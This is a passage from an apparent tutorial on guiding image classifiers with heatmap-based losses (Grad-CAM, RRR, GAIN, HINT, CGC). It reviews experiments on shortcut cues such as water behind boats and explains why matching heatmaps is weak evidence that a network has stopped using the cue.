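The first is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second is small when the heat lies in the marked region, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. One step with an annotated image goes as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the classification loss.
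2. Compute the heatmap for the correct class. With Grad-CAM, this takes a backward pass.
3. Compare the heatmap with the marked region to get $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$.
4. Run another backward pass from the total loss to find how it changes with each of the network's weights.
5. Adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Step 4 works only if the heatmap and the comparison are differentiable, so that the effect of a small weight change on the loss can be calculated. IoU is unsuitable because it only counts whether each cell is above or below the cut-off, so a small change in a cell's value usually leaves the IoU the same and gives no signal for how to adjust the weights. The share of heat inside the region changes smoothly, so it can be used instead. Because a Grad-CAM map already contains gradients, step 4 has to compute gradients of gradients, which slows training.

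In the CAM toy example, the weights are 1 and 0.5. If the first feature map responds to a bird in the top left cell and the second to water in the two lower cells, the heatmap has 4 on the bird and 1 in each water cell, so 67% of the heat is on the bird. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ be minus this share. Its gradient is −0.22 for the bird weight and 0.44 for the water weight. Ignoring the classification loss, a step of size 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$ changes the weights to 1.11 and 0.28, and the share rises to 80%. The network now relies less on the water, which adds 0.28 to the score instead of 0.5. In a deep network, however, the same step also changes the filters that produce the feature maps, so the loss can also fall in other ways.

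### Penalizing gradients at the input

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied the penalty to pixel gradients instead of a class activation map. Let $m_{nd}$ be 1 if input value $d$ of image $n$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. With $P_{nk}$ for the probability of class $k$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \sum_n\sum_d\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log P_{nk}\Big)^2$$

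The penalty used by Ross and colleagues shrinks the gradients in irrelevant places and does not constrain the rest. They chose not to enlarge the relevant gradients because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

They tested this on handwritten digits. Each training image had a small grey square in a random corner, and the square's shade indicated the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. A small fully connected network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% when trained and tested without the squares. With a penalty on the squares, accuracy returned to that level. The test favoured the method because the researchers knew exactly which pixels held the cue, and the cue didn't touch the digit.

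$\lambda$ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on validation images, and if those images contain the same misleading cue as the training images, a network that uses it will score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about equally large.

The method also has a version that needs no annotations. It trains one network, finds the inputs with the largest gradients, penalizes the next network for large gradients on those inputs, and repeats. On the digits, one repetition was enough to restore the accuracy. A person still has to choose among the resulting networks, and some of the later ones relied on the squares again.

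### GAIN and the boats without water

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, made the Grad-CAM map itself part of training. Their guided attention inference network, GAIN, first removes the highlighted region from the image $I$:

$$I^{*c} = I - T(L^c)\odot I$$

Here $L^c$ is the heatmap enlarged to the size of the image, and $T$ turns it into a mask with values near 1 above a threshold and near 0 below it, with a gradual transition to keep it differentiable. The network then processes $I^{*c}$, and the loss includes the score the class still gets. If the network can still recognize a dog by its legs after the face is removed, the loss is high, so training favours heatmaps that include the legs. The method resembles adversarial erasing but needs only one training run.

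This part of the loss uses no annotations and doesn't distinguish an object from its surroundings, so if water is evidence for "boat", the heatmap should include the water too. An extended version therefore adds the squared difference between the heatmap and an outline of the object, for the few images that have an outline.

To see whether the network still relied on water, Li and colleagues collected 50 photographs of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. They chose outlined training images at random from all classes, and the table shows how many of them showed boats.

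| Test images | Ordinary training | GAIN, no outlines | 9 boat outlines | 78 boat outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC validation set | 83% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Boats without water | 42% | 48% | 64% | 84% |
| Water without boats | 30% | 62% | 68% | 84% |

The ordinary network reported a boat in 70% of the pictures that showed only water, despite its 83% on the validation set.

In a second experiment, a network had to tell which way an industrial camera was facing from small marks and gaps on its surface. After ordinary training, the network did no better than guessing on new backgrounds and viewpoints. After training with boxes around the marks in 40 of the 700 training images, it got every test image right. Both experiments measure predictions after the background has changed, which is much better evidence of what the network uses than a heatmap that matches the annotations more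 closely.

### HINT and human attention

Models that answer questions about pictures can take a different shortcut, since they can often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, a model that answers "yellow" to "What color are the bananas?" will usually be right without using the image. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to make such a model depend on the image regions that people use.

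Their human data came from an experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question. These maps covered about 6% of the training data. The model works with regions proposed by an object detector, and a region's importance $\alpha$ is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. Human and network importance have different scales, so HINT compares only their order:

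$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{(r',\,r)}\big|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\big|$$

The loss is summed over all pairs of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. If people rank the bananas above the fruit stand, but the network scores the bananas 0.1 and the stand 0.5, the pair adds 0.4 to the loss.

The main test was VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers change between training and testing. For example, "tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport" questions in training and "volleyball" in the test. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%, while training the model's attention weights to match the human maps left it at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that attention affects only what reaches the later layers, and those layers may not use it. When the researchers covered image regions one at a time, the changes in the model's score had a rank correlation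 of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

The model's agreement with people remained weak. The rank correlation between its region importance and human attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18.

Eye-tracking data could replace the sharpening maps in this loss, because the loss requires only a ranking of regions. But the network would then also learn to give weight to regions that people looked at only to rule them out.

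### Choosing the loss, the layer and the annotations

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four localization losses on the PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs. To show what each loss rewards, the table gives its value for the 4 by 4 heatmap used earlier to compare localization measures, where the object fills the four central cells. It also gives values for a map with all its heat in one object cell and a map with a value of 1 everywhere. Lower values are better.

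| Loss | Earlier heatmap | One object cell | 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: minus the share of heat on the object | −0.80 | −1 (best possible) | −0.25 |
| L1: average difference from the marked region | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| RRR*: squared heat outside the object | 0.20 | 0 (best possible) | 12 |
| Cross-entropy inside the object | 0.60 | infinite | 0 (best possible) |

The cross-entropy loss does not penalize a map that covers the whole picture, so it does not discourage the network from using the background. The L1 loss favors a map that fills the marked region evenly, even if the network needs only the bird's head. The energy loss does not constrain which parts of the region the network uses.

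In the experiments, the energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of heat on the object, and L1 gave the best trade-off between classification and IoU. The first result is expected, because the energy loss is the share of heat with its sign reversed. A more useful result is that the energy loss works well even with sloppy annotations. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, it hardly affected networks trained with the energy loss but clearly harmed those trained with L1.

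This training can work with boxes on only a small fraction of the images. It was tested on B-cos networks, which are designed so that each pixel's contribution to the score can be computed directly. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images, or 25 photographs, the share of heat inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. The training also worked on ordinary networks, most consistently at the last layer.

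Guidance usually lowered accuracy on ordinary test photographs, although a few networks became more accurate. A drop is expected because the test photographs have the same kinds of background as the training photographs, so a network that ignores the background loses useful information.

The Waterbirds-100 dataset removes that advantage. In its training images, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, but in the test images either bird can be on either background. Rao and colleagues used boxes for 1% of the training images and averaged their results over four runs, again with B-cos networks.

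| Training | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% |

Even the best result for waterbirds on land is only a little better than guessing between two classes, but a further experiment makes the improvement more convincing. Rao and colleagues also trained the network to classify the background by guiding it towards everything outside the box. The training labels stayed the same, since bird and background always match in training. The network now classified 62.8% of the waterbirds on land as "land" and the other 37.2% as "water". The "water" share was 43.4% without guidance and 56.1% with guidance towards the bird. Guidance towards the bird and guidance towards the background therefore shifted the same predictions in opposite directions, which a general side effect of the extra loss could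 not easily do.

### When random regions work just as well

The results on VQA-CP failed a similar check. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated HINT and a related method, SCR, with deliberately wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human importance scores, so the model learned to depend on what people had ignored, and in others they used random scores.

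| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Without any of these losses, accuracy was 40.1%. The differences between the versions were not statistically significant.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from regularization, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The extra loss interferes with learning the usual answers, and on VQA-CP the usual answers are wrong at test time. Two other findings fit this explanation. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%, and on a dataset where the usual answers stay the same, it lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. They then replaced the human maps with a crude penalty that pushes the scores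 of all answers towards zero. Applied to 1% of the training data, this penalty reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

Training with the relevant regions did have some effect on what the model used. It produced more correct answers in which the most influential region was one of the three that people considered most relevant, but the share was still only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underestimate the benefit of guidance because the relevant object is often missing from the model's input. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, marking that region can't teach the model to recognize cows. In their experiments, only 30% of the training questions had all the information needed to answer them.

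They added the missing objects during training and tested on questions with complete information, again with changed answer frequencies. The gain from VisFIS, which combines several guidance losses, rose from 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. It was only 3.9 points when they chose the regions by location without checking their content. Guiding a model toward the right content therefore seems to matter once its input includes that content. HINT improved less, from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. Adding the missing objects also requires detailed annotations that most datasets lack.

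### Consistent heatmaps without masks

Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) trains on heatmaps without any marked regions. Its loss asks that when an image is flipped or cropped, the heatmap change in the same way. Let $g(x_i)$ be the heatmap for image $x_i$ and $T_i$ the transformation chosen for that image. For a batch of $n$ images, the loss for image $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

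where sim measures the similarity of two maps and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is low if the transformed heatmap resembles the heatmap of the transformed image more than it resembles the heatmaps of other images. A fixed blob in the centre would do badly, because it would match every image equally well.

Akter and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without this loss on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, covering three types of tumour. They used the tumour outlines only for testing, and averaged the results over five splits of the patients.

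| Measure | Without CGC | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Highest point on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization improved, but the three faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion and deletion changed by no more than the standard deviation between the splits (0.06 to 0.07), so neither the apparent gain nor the apparent loss is clear. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localization should not count as evidence of better faithfulness.

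The study covers one dataset, one network design and one heatmap method, with a single random seed. It does not numerically measure consistency under transformations, the property that CGC trains for. Some of the random crops kept as little as 8% of the image and may have cut out the whole tumour.

Even with CGC, 82% of the heat lies outside the tumour. The coarse grid probably explains some of this, but earlier research also found that a network can predict the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as cues to which slice of the scan someone selected. The CGC loss does not discourage a network from using this information, because a heatmap over the skull can move with the image as consistently as one over the tumour.

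### How a network can satisfy the loss and keep the shortcut

A heatmap that marks the right region doesn't rule out the shortcut either, because a deep network can move evidence from one location to another. In the bird example, the filters could change until a feature map responds in the top left cell whenever there is water below it. The heatmap would then highlight only the bird, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ would be at its minimum, but painting over the water would still lower the score. This is possible in ResNet-50 because cells in its last layer have receptive fields wider than the image, so a cell over the bird can also respond to the water. A penalty on pixel gradients makes this harder, because those gradients measure how the score depends on the water pixels themselves.

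The network can also use the background to lower a competing class's score. For example, if the waterbird and landbird scores are both 2 and water lowers only the landbird score, to −1, the probability of "waterbird" rises from 50% to 95%, but the waterbird heatmap doesn't highlight the water. A loss computed only from the correct class's heatmap would not penalize this use of the background.

A third possibility is saturation, which can cause a gradient-based loss to miss a cue. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can vanish when the network is very confident.

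A better heatmap after such training is therefore weak evidence that the network has stopped using the background cue, because the training optimized the heatmap itself. A stronger test is to change the cue and check the predictions. Researchers can remove the cue (boats on land), make it random (the grey squares) or reverse it (waterbirds on land). If the network no longer uses the cue, its accuracy should stay about the same in all three cases.

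Such a test shows that the network depends less on the cue, but the VQA-CP results show that the marked regions may not be the reason. Checking whether they are requires a second network trained with the same loss but random regions. The brain tumour network, which had no marked regions, still needs to be tested on scans in which the choice of slice no longer reveals the type of tumour.
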